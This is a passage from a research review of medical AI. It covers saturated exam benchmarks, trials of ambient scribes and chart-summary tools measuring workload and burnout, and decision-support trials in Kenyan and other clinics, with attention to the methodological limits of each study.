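| 2024 | o1, 96.5% | HealthBench: GPT-4o, 32.0% |
| 2025 | GPT-5.1, 96.4% | HealthBench: GPT-5, 67.2% |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 96.4% | HealthBench Professional: GPT-5.6 Sol, 60.5%; BRIE: Claude Opus 4.7, 78% of expected facts |

An exam that once exaggerated what models could do in a clinic can later hide real improvement. MedQA scores made medical AI look nearly finished from 2022 to 2024 and stalled from 2024 onwards. HealthBench contradicts both impressions, since OpenAI's score on it more than doubled between GPT-4o and GPT-5. MedQA could not have shown a gain of that size, because GPT-4o already answered at least 85% of the 68 original questions in Bedi's study correctly and so had at most 15 percentage points left to gain.

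The wider set of 3,076 questions that Nananukul and Kejriwal used shows how little information remains in such tests. All twelve models answered the same 47% of the questions correctly, so those questions no longer help to compare them. No model answered another 3.5% correctly, and a few of those questions may have the wrong answer on file.

Gains have been different on other question sets. On the Indian entrance exams, the best score rose by ten points between 2023 and 2026, to 84%, which is still below the 90% given for human experts. On PubMedQA, which asks whether a study's abstract supports a conclusion, the best score rose only from 81.2% to 81.6%. Judged by that test alone, medical models would seem to have barely improved in three years.

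Some researchers are trying to build exams that stay useful over time. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) describes one whose developers can generate new questions, as BRIE's can. But answering new exam questions still doesn't require searching through a patient's record.

### How the request mix changes measured progress

A single number for progress in clinical work depends on how much weight each task receives. One simple approach is to multiply the gain on each task by its share of clinicians' requests and add up the results:

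progress = Σ (task share × gain)

In MedAlign, about 17% of the requests resembled exam questions and 83% did not. Suppose a new model gains 35 points on exam-like tasks and 5 points on everything else. The first figure is close to the real rise on MedQA between Codex and the best models in 2026, while the second is invented for the example. A benchmark made only of exam questions would show a gain of 35 points. Weighted by what clinicians asked for, the gain is:

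0.17 × 35 + 0.83 × 5 = 10.1 points

The result depends heavily on the mix of requests. If half of them resembled exam questions, as may be true on MedArena, the same model would gain 20 points. A hospital where doctors mostly want quick answers about treatment would benefit much more from the model than one where they mostly want summaries.

If the two gains are swapped, so that the model improves by 5 points on exam-like tasks and 35 on the rest, the weighted gain is about 30 points but the exam score rises by only 5. This could well happen with models that already score 95% on exams, because most of their room for improvement is in other work.

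Weights can also reverse a ranking. A second model that gained 10 points on exam-like tasks and 12 on the others would look far worse on an exam than the first model, which gained 35. But the second model's weighted gain would be larger, at 11.7 points compared with 10.1.

The formula's main weakness is that it treats every request as equally important. Help with one difficult diagnosis may matter more to a patient than fifty summaries, though the summaries may save the doctor more time. A hospital could replace the shares with estimates of time saved or harm avoided, but someone would have to measure those first. The gains also need a common scale, because five points on a summary graded by a panel of language models may not be worth the same as five points of exam accuracy.

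### Training for the exam

If exam questions are the usual test of a medical model, developers will tend to train on similar material and keep the version with the highest score. This does no harm if exam skill carries over to the rest of clinical work, but some evidence suggests that better exam scores can come at the expense of other skills.

In *MedAlign*, Fleming and colleagues compared Llama 2 models with versions that other teams had trained further on medical text. The medical versions mostly scored lower on clinicians' requests about patient records. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) found the reverse on exams, where medical models consistently beat general ones of the same size on MedQA and three similar question sets. In both studies the general models were Llama 2, in sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A team that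 judged its medical training by MedQA would have seen progress, even though its model might have become worse at handling clinicians' requests about patient records.

The cause is less clear. Training on short questions and answers may have weakened the models' ability to follow unusual instructions or use a long text. The MedAlign comparison also relied on automatic measures, which are poor at separating models of similar strength. A model that had learned to answer briefly could score lower because of its style.

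The table from Alaa's experiment shows a similar pattern. Five of the seven models came from the top of a leaderboard for medical language models. Four of those five beat the general-purpose Llama 3 on MedQA, but none of them beat it on real cases. With only seven models this could be chance, but we would expect the same result if their makers had been selecting for exam scores.

In Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiment, removing the answer options lowered scores most for two versions of MedGemma, Google's medical model. They lost 40.0 and 37.6 points, compared with an average of 31.3. This suggests that medical training made them more dependent on the options. However, the study did not include the general Gemma models they came from, and on the MedBullets cases alone the smaller MedGemma lost slightly less than average.

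These results do not show that specialising a model for medicine is a mistake. MedGemma 27B outscored two much larger general models on the exams, and the physicians in Feng's study preferred a specialised product to three leading general ones. The risk comes from using a narrow test to decide whether specialising has worked. A developer can reduce this risk by also testing each new version on record-based tasks and comparing it with the general model it started from.

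## Evidence on workload and burnout

Hospitals have tested language models on paperwork including visit notes, summaries of patient records, discharge summaries and replies to patients' messages. The most studied tool is the ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the clinician to edit and sign. The studies mostly measure how long the work takes, how hard it feels and how burnt out clinicians are, and these results are often inconsistent.

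### How researchers measure workload and burnout

Burnout is work-related exhaustion and detachment, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. The Mini-Z 2.0 covers burnout, stress and the work environment. Total scores run from 10 to 50, and higher is better. The Professional Fulfillment Index (PFI) has a fulfilment scale and a burnout score, which combines scales for exhaustion and disengagement from other people. The burnout score usually runs from 0 to 4, and the standard cut-off for clinically significant burnout is 1.33.

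The NASA Task Load Index measures how demanding a task felt. People rate its mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, along with their own performance, each usually from 0 to 100. A version for physicians has four items and a total score from 0 to 400. People can fill in the index after a single task, whereas burnout builds up over months.

Researchers mostly measure clinicians' time using electronic health record logs, which show how long a clinician had a note open and how much work they did outside scheduled hours (often called "pajama time"). Logs are more objective than memory, but they can overstate the time spent writing because a doctor may leave a note open while talking to a patient.

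Saving time and reducing burnout are separate outcomes. Editing a drafted note can take as long as writing one and still be less tiring. A doctor who saves 20 minutes a day may still be exhausted because of night shifts or staff shortages, or because the clinic fills that time with another patient.

Clinicians know whether software is writing their notes, so researchers cannot blind them. A control group helps rule out other causes of a change, such as a quieter season, but clinicians may still report less exhaustion simply because they expected the tool to help.

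### Randomised trials of ambient scribes

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial that Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) began in November 2024. They randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The table gives the difference between each scribe group's change and the usual-care group's, with 95% confidence intervals.

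| Outcome | Better direction | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in note | Lower | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Mini-Z, 10–50 | Higher | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |
| Physician task load, 0–400 | Lower | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| PFI work exhaustion, 0–4 | Lower | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

DAX had no clear effect on time, yet its users' questionnaire scores improved at least as much as those of Nabla users. If saving time were the main reason users felt better, we would expect Nabla to improve well-being more. But the intervals for time overlap, so DAX may have saved about as much time as Nabla.

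Nabla saved little time. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average time per note fell by 41 seconds in the Nabla group and by 18 seconds in the usual-care group. With roughly 300 visits per physician, the extra 23 seconds add up to about two hours over the trial. Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, so if the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 80 seconds in each.

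The well-being scores were secondary outcomes, and Lukac and colleagues call for larger trials at several centres to confirm them. Physicians in both scribe groups reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most commonly omissions and wrong pronouns.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) presents a University of Wisconsin trial whose two main outcomes were burnout and professional fulfilment. The team randomly divided 66 clinicians into three groups that received Abridge's AI scribe at different times, so those still waiting served as a comparison. The trial lasted 24 weeks, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials, and clinicians completed 99.7% of the surveys.

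Of the clinicians, 56.1% had high work exhaustion without the scribe and 35.4% had it with the scribe. The share with high fulfilment rose from 25.8% to 41.5%. However, the main analysis compared average scores and adjusted for the passage of time, and Consultant360 reports that the gain in fulfilment was not statistically significant in that analysis.

Time in notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour workday. Work outside scheduled hours fell by 0.19 hours, but converting the logs to a standard workday had produced some extreme values, and the reduction was no longer significant after the researchers removed the top 3%.

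The larger time saving in Wisconsin may partly reflect heavier use, since the typical clinician there used the scribe for 71% of notes. The participants were also volunteers who had to be willing to use the scribe, own an Apple mobile device and see at least 20 patients a week. Doctors who dislike such tools or see few patients may benefit less.

In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 volunteers at Duke try two scribes in random order. The analysis covers the 136 who answered the surveys. Satisfaction with the workflow rose by 2.51 points on a seven-point scale with one product and 1.91 with the other. The preferred product also reduced daily time in notes by 3.19 minutes more than the other (95% confidence interval 1.50 to 4.87). Personal and work-related burnout, measured with a Copenhagen questionnaire, fell with both products, and they did not differ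 meaningfully on burnout or after-hours work.

A crossover trial like this is a good way to choose between products because it compares each clinician's experience with both. But no clinicians in the trial continued with usual care, so it cannot show how much of the fall in burnout came from having a scribe at all.

### Scribe studies without a control group

*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) compares clinicians in six health systems before and after 30 days of using an AI scribe. One co-author is affiliated with Abridge, which sells scribes. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports that among 263 clinicians, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, and after-hours documentation fell by 0.90 hours a week.

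The same study reports 74% lower odds of burnout, but the two percentages alone imply odds only about 41% lower. The 74% figure probably describes the change for an individual clinician in the statistical model. The 13-point fall is easier to use for a hospital estimating how many staff might benefit.

Non-response is a bigger problem in the pilots at Mass General Brigham and Emory. Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* (2025) reports that 873 clinicians at Mass General Brigham received surveys, and about 22% of users answered after 84 days. HealthDay's *Ambient documentation technology helps to reduce clinician burnout* reports that burnout fell from 52.6% to 30.7%. If burnout did not change among the 78% who did not reply, the fall across the whole group would be about five points, not 22. At Emory, only 11% replied.

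Some clinics found no clear change in burnout. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports no significant change in the distribution of burnout symptoms. According to the logs, the 45 of 79 participants who used the scribe most saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The average for all participants was probably lower. Most of the doctors surveyed believed they had saved hours a week.

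Two reports from autumn 2026 also describe time savings. Bruce (2026) reports in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* that after-hours work fell by up to 16.6%, and that advanced practice providers regained 2.5 times as much time per day as physicians. These percentages are the best results, so typical savings were smaller. Wong (2026) summarises a study in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, in which documentation time fell modestly but notes grew longer. Longer notes may shift some of the work to the next clinician who reads the chart.

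*Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* pools 14 studies of various AI tools, none of them randomised, and finds a moderate reduction in workload and burnout (a standardised mean difference of −0.71). *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pools 13 studies of AI scribes, two of them randomised. Its 95% prediction intervals for burnout include no effect. These intervals estimate where the true effect in a new setting is likely to lie, so a hospital cannot count on a scribe reducing burnout even if scribes help on average. DAX and Abridge dominate this literature, so it is weak evidence about other products.

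Many of the studies are too short to show whether the benefit lasts once the novelty wears off. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, also criticise earlier work in emergency medicine for short observation periods and low adoption. They followed a 13-month rollout at Stanford, but their stated outcome was documentation time during shifts, which cannot show whether the scribes reduce burnout.

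### Where the saved time went

Observers in Singapore timed nine clinicians during 169 consultations, some with an ambient AI scribe and some without. Tan (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, reports that documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient with the scribe. Total time per patient barely changed, from 13.7 minutes to 13.2. Doctors spent 77.1% of the consultation in eye contact with the patient, up from 69.6%. They seem to have used the saved time to attend to the patient rather than to see patients faster. The clinicians were experienced users and were not randomly assigned, so the result may not apply to beginners.

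*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found a much larger saving in simulated consultations. Documentation took up 36.3% of a visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one, a 69% reduction, which is several times the reduction in Singapore or at UCLA. The gap with UCLA must be partly because doctors there left the scribe off in most visits. Even in the simulation, visits with a scribe were not significantly shorter overall.

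Few studies show directly whether clinics filled the saved time with more patients. At UCLA, each group had roughly 24,000 visits, so doctors with a scribe did not appear to see more people, but two months may be too short for a clinic to change its schedules. In the six-system study, clinicians agreed more strongly, by 0.51 points, that they could fit in an urgent patient. This measures their willingness, and the number of patients they saw may not have changed.

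Software scribes can also save hospitals money. After the Wisconsin trial, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, and Afshar and Baumann put the saving at $4.4 million. Replacing a human scribe with software may achieve this without letting the doctor go home any earlier.

### Tools that search or summarise the record

Duke tested Scout, its record-search tool, in a randomised trial before opening it to the whole health system (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026, *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*). The 20 participants came from seven specialties and included physicians, advanced practice providers and transplant coordinators. Each worked through ten patients' charts, five with Scout and five with the record software alone, for a total of 200 cases. The order of the two conditions was randomised.

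Senior physicians wrote a task for each specialty, such as preparing a cancer patient's details for a meeting about treatment. They then graded the finished work without knowing who had done it or whether that person had used Scout.

The average time fell by 37.6% (95% confidence interval 31.1% to 43.5%), from 9.67 to 6.03 minutes. Workload on the NASA index fell by 8.74 points out of 100. Effort and mental demand fell most, but frustration did not change significantly.

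The researchers decided in advance to accept an average quality loss of at most half a point on a ten-point scale. Scout met this standard for accuracy, completeness and relevance, and scored 0.84 points higher on completeness. Participants nevertheless rated their own performance slightly worse when they used Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel more confident about facts they have found themselves.

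The trial is good evidence that Scout speeds up this kind of work, but it left out anyone who already knew the patients. A doctor who has followed a patient for years may save less time. The tasks were also meant to take 5 to 15 minutes. Gao and colleagues expect larger savings on longer jobs, such as filling in big registry forms, which is plausible but untested. They did not measure burnout.

A second check showed that an automated judge can flag too many errors. GPT-4.1 examined 187 claims that Scout had made about five patients and flagged 17 as unsupported. People who checked the charts found support for 11 of the 17. Two more were correct but lacked a proper citation, which leaves four errors. The published error rates for Stanford's ChatEHR come from a similar method and may be too high for the same reason. The judge missed no errors in this small sample, so it could still help decide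 which claims a person should check.

In May 2026, Yeh and colleagues surveyed 100 early Scout users, of whom 66% agreed that Scout would reduce their burnout, 22% were neutral and 8% disagreed. These answers are predictions by people who had chosen to use the tool, not measurements of burnout. Users who had stopped using Scout may also have been less likely to respond. In the usage logs, only 46% of users followed for six months were still active in the sixth. Respondents reported saving 5 to 15 minutes per patient on chart review. The trial found a saving of 3.6 minutes per task, but respondents' everyday tasks may have been longer than those in the trial.

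UCLA measured the effect of chart summaries on burnout more directly. Its trial registration, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, describes a plan to randomise 284 outpatient clinicians to usual care or to summaries built into Epic's record software. The main outcome was task load over 90 days.

Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports that task load fell by 27.4 points out of 400 and work exhaustion by 0.24 points, while the tool saved 1.2 seconds per charting encounter. Clinicians interacted with only 14.2% of the 74,474 summaries, and the monthly rate fell by about half between the first month and the third, to 10.5%. More than half of users (57.1%) raised concerns about inaccuracies or other limitations.

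A tool that clinicians mostly ignored reduced exhaustion about as much as Nabla did, which is surprising. The summaries may have helped with the few patients whose charts were hardest to read. Clinicians may also have rated their work as easier because they had been given something new, while those in the control group were disappointed to go without. A comparison with usual care can't separate these explanations. The same doubt applies to the questionnaire results in the scribe trials.

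The setting may affect how useful a summary is. *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments* (Lin, 2026), a set of notes from a conference for Epic's users, describes a pilot at Hartford in which outpatient use dropped quickly but hospital teams were very happy with draft summaries of the patient's stay. An outpatient doctor may already know the patient, while a hospital doctor often has to write up a long stay that colleagues managed.

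Errors can also cancel out the benefit. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* reports a pilot with no definite reduction in cognitive load. Clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases, and 45% of the summaries were not thorough enough.

### Drafted discharge summaries

In August 2025, Stanford began a ten-week pilot of MedAgentBrief, which drafts discharge summaries with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every morning, 11 hospital doctors on one unit received drafts for their patients by email and could edit or ignore the drafts. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that the doctors used text from the drafts in 57% of 384 discharges.

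Average burnout fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on the 0-to-4 scale, below the 1.33 cut-off. However, TechTarget reports that burnout rose in two of the ten doctors who answered the survey and cognitive load rose in three. With so few doctors and no control group, a change in staffing or in the patients on the unit could have caused much of the difference.

Doctors using AI-drafted discharge summaries thought they were saving more than ten minutes per summary, according to Stanford Report's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, but the logs showed a saving of at most three minutes, which was not statistically significant. The researchers think checking a draft felt like less effort than starting from a blank page. They also warn that the benefit could disappear if hospitals then ask doctors to see more patients.

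The doctors gave detailed feedback on 100 drafts. They found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented content in 2%. They judged that 88% had no potential for harm and that one draft was likely to cause moderate harm. That draft said that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the nine-day treatment was complete and that the tablets were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided that this draft posed no risk. The doctors did not predict severe harm from any draft, but 100 drafts are too few to rule out a rare serious error.

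Some omissions had little to do with the model's ability to summarise. The software wrote each draft overnight, so it could not include events from the next morning. It also missed some laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes.

### Drafted replies to patients

Patients' electronic messages are another large source of work. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a study from UC San Diego Health, reports that health systems had already tried charging fees for messages, having care teams sort them and using standard replies. UC San Diego Health was among the first health systems to use draft replies generated inside Epic's software.

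In another early pilot, clinicians also felt better without saving measurable time. They used about 20% of the drafts, and the time they spent reading and writing messages did not change, but their task-load scores fell from 61.3 to 47.3 and their work exhaustion scores from 1.95 to 1.62. The pilot had no control group, so it does not establish that the drafts caused the improvement.

A good draft reply does not necessarily save time. Fox reports in *GenAI-enabled EHRs match human clinicians in messaging, new study shows* that a language model's replies at NYU Langone matched clinicians' for accuracy, completeness and empathy, but were more complex and long-winded. A doctor has to read the whole draft before sending it, and shortening it takes more time.

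*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues, which found that messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent. Giving the drafting software access to the appointment book might therefore save doctors more time than improving its medical knowledge.

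### Whether a benchmark could have predicted these results

Benchmarks mostly measure the quality of a model's output, and in these studies quality was a poor guide to time saved. In the Scout trial, the work took 38% less time with the tool, while accuracy was only 0.20 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed the main benefit. The drafted replies were of high quality, but any time saving was hard to find.

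MedHELM's scores could also have misled readers. Models scored highest on patient communication and clinical notes, but hospital logs show small or uncertain time savings from drafted replies and AI scribes. MedHELM tested general models on fixed tasks, so its scores can't be compared directly with results for the products in the trials. Even with scores for those products, readers could not have predicted that UCLA doctors would leave their scribes off in two thirds of visits.

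A benchmark could still have predicted some failures. The breast surgery team might have found the errors and omissions by testing the software on old charts before giving it to clinicians. A test on old discharge summaries could have found missing laboratory results. It would not have shown that the software left out events from the final morning unless the test's makers had cut off each record at the time the software would write its draft.

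Nobody has properly tested how well benchmark scores predict changes in workload or burnout. That would require scoring many tools on the same benchmark, then measuring the same outcomes for each in trials. Duke's crossover study compared two scribe products under similar conditions, but with only two products, even random scores would have a 50% chance of ranking the better one higher.

The benchmarks available when the trials began also differed by task. ACI-Bench, a public benchmark for scribes made up of role-played consultations with matching notes, had existed since 2023, before the UCLA trial. MedAlign, which tests models on questions about long records, was available before the Scout trial, but Duke's physicians still wrote their own tasks to match the work of each specialty. NYU Langone was able to study drafted replies in 2024 even though neither ArchEHR-QA nor MedHELM had been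 released.

Even a well-matched score can go out of date during a trial. Afshar and Baumann point out that a scribe may not work the same way in week 15 as it did in week 2. The Wisconsin team could not control updates to the scribe and was not guaranteed notice of them, so it monitored the scribe's use every two weeks for sudden changes.

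## Evidence on decisions and patient outcomes

A language model that advises clinicians can improve patients' health only if it changes what the clinicians do. Researchers have looked for effects on how well clinicians solve written cases, the decisions they make in real clinics, and what happens to their patients afterwards. The results can differ across these outcomes, because a clinician may ignore good advice, and a child with a viral fever will usually recover whatever the clinician decides.

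### Trials on written cases

In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through standardised diagnostic cases, some with a language model and some with only their usual resources. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* gives median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model working alone did better than the physicians who had access to it, so much of its ability did not carry over into their answers. Bean and colleagues later found the same problem with members of the public.

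*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of workflows in which clinicians and an AI system collaborate on a diagnosis. A benchmark that scores only the model's answers cannot measure how well the clinicians and the system work together.

O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, used test results from 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, Google's experimental medical model, and one without. Specialists who did not know which assessments had used AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of those made with it and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively.

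The real data also exposed a weakness in AMIE, which had the text of the scan reports but not the dates. For one patient, its output stated that two measurements of how well the heart pumped contradicted each other and that one must be wrong. Both were right, and they differed because the patient had received treatment between the scans. The cardiologists were working from old records, so the trial could not affect anyone's health. Some of the researchers were Google employees.

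*Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of 200 written cases in which the tests and referrals recommended by the models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. Some of the extra tests might have found a disease that the physicians missed, but checking this would require doing the tests.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

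Much of the evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then work under supervision for a year. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check the officers' work.

In the first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback. Penda's own staff audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports a review of 1,469 records from later that year. A panel of physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them, even though 99% of the guidance on managing patients agreed with local guidelines. At that rate, the chance of finding no harmful advice in 100 cases would have been well under 1%, so the two groups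 of reviewers probably applied different standards, or the tool had changed.

The second version uses GPT-4o and runs in the background whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or medications. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow mark comes with optional advice. A red alert warns of a serious problem, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing. In one case, a red alert helped a clinician notice and remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

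In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared visits to clinicians with and without the tool. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table gives results from March onwards, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

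| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided | Error rate without and with the tool (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22–41%) | 11.3 | 28% and 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1–19%) | 27.8 | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7–24%) | 18.1 | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7–18%) | 13.9 | 57% and 49% |

The last column is derived from the other two. For example, avoiding one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits lowers the error rate by 5.5 percentage points, and if that is 16% of the original rate, the original rate was about 35%. By the panel's standard, about half of the visits still had a treatment error when clinicians used the tool. However, pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29).

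The physicians could judge only what the clinicians had written down, so a clinician who asked about a symptom without recording the answer would seem not to have asked. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, typically about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Their visits were also longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

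The effect depended heavily on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. Penda also fixed slow responses and adjusted the alerts during the first month, so coaching may not explain the whole improvement. The underlying model was GPT-4o throughout, so its benchmark scores could not have predicted the change.

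Patients in the AI group did not report clearly better health than the others. When Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% had no follow-up data. Some other answers are also hard to interpret. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). A patient who wanted an antibiotic may have been satisfied to get one, so counting further visits as failures could make bad prescribing look better.

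Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths, one in each group. The tool generated red alerts for both patients who died. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have access to the tool. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician did have access, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis and reporting.

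### The randomised trial of patients' health

Four days after that study ended, a trial began in the same network with patients' health as its main outcome. PATH (2025), the global health organisation that sponsored it, said it wanted to know whether AI could reduce missed diagnoses and unnecessary repeat visits. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

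In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failure, without knowing which group the patient was in.

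Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group but less than 9% of the control group. If treatment failed more often there, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. Still, a result whose direction depends on the adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

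The same six physicians reviewed notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a more favourable rating were higher for notes from the AI group, by 74% for the diagnosis and 71% for the treatment plan. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is based on this result. But the researchers found no clear improvement in specific decisions about antibiotic or malaria prescribing, treatment for high blood pressure, or referrals for malnourished children. Few patients had some of these conditions, so the trial could have missed a real improvement. Antibiotic costs fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model.

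Clinicians often did not fully follow the model's advice. The physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The physicians judged the officers' response clinically justified in only 28.4%.

Several features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. It added no incentives to use the tool, whereas results in the earlier study improved after Penda started coaching. Some officers in the control group may have used AI Consult in the earlier study and kept what they had learned. By the end of that study, clinicians with the tool were making fewer of the mistakes that set off a red alert.

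Fourteen days may also be too short for some harms to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, says AI Consult helped her catch a sign she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Sending the child home could have caused serious harm, but it might not have appeared within two weeks.

### When doctors see the patient as well as the notes

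A study in Nigeria shows why ratings based on notes need caution. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared the opinions of physicians who read the notes with those of doctors who had seen the patients. According to the project's registration, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck), community health workers at two clinics wrote a note about each patient, received feedback from a language model, and wrote a second note. A fully trained doctor also saw the patient and reviewed the health worker's notes without knowing which came after the feedback.

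The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients, according to the AEA RCT Registry. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the plans made with the model's help, but the doctors on site saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. In laboratory testing, the model's feedback led to fewer negative malaria tests but more negative tests for urinary infections and anaemia. It did not significantly increase the number of cases found.

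The Penda ratings also came from physicians who had only the notes, so the ratings may overstate the improvement in care. The size of any overstatement is unknown, because the Nigerian health workers had a different role and used a different tool from those in Kenya. The Nigerian study could not show an effect on patients' health, because the doctor on site was in charge of every patient's treatment.

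### Trials that measured deaths

*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback for emergency physicians in San Diego. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, read patients' records and checked whether their sepsis care had met a national quality measure. Physicians in the intervention group got an email about each case soon after the patient's discharge. The others got feedback usually three or four months later, and only on the small sample of cases the hospital reported to the government.

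Care met the measure for 82.9% of patients in the feedback group and 70.1% in the other group. Most of the difference came from a rule that physicians must give a large volume of fluid or record a reason for giving less, so some physicians may have documented their reasons better without changing the treatment. Deaths within 30 days and admissions to intensive care did not differ significantly between the groups, but with 301 patients the trial was too small to detect anything other than a very large difference. Boussina and colleagues also point out the lack of good evidence that meeting this measure improves survival.

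The evidence on deaths is stronger for some AI systems that are not language models. The review that describes Goh's trial also covers software that reads electrocardiograms and warns doctors when a patient has a high risk of dying. In a randomised trial with 15,965 hospital patients, 3.6% died within 90 days when doctors received the software's reports and warnings, compared with 4.3% when they did not. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of a system that automatically calls an emergency team when a patient is getting worse. That study also found fewer deaths, but it showed only an association, which is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. Both systems are for hospital patients, who die often enough for a study of realistic size to detect a difference,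 whereas only six of the 9,691 patients in the Kenyan trial died.

### Why outcome evidence is scarce

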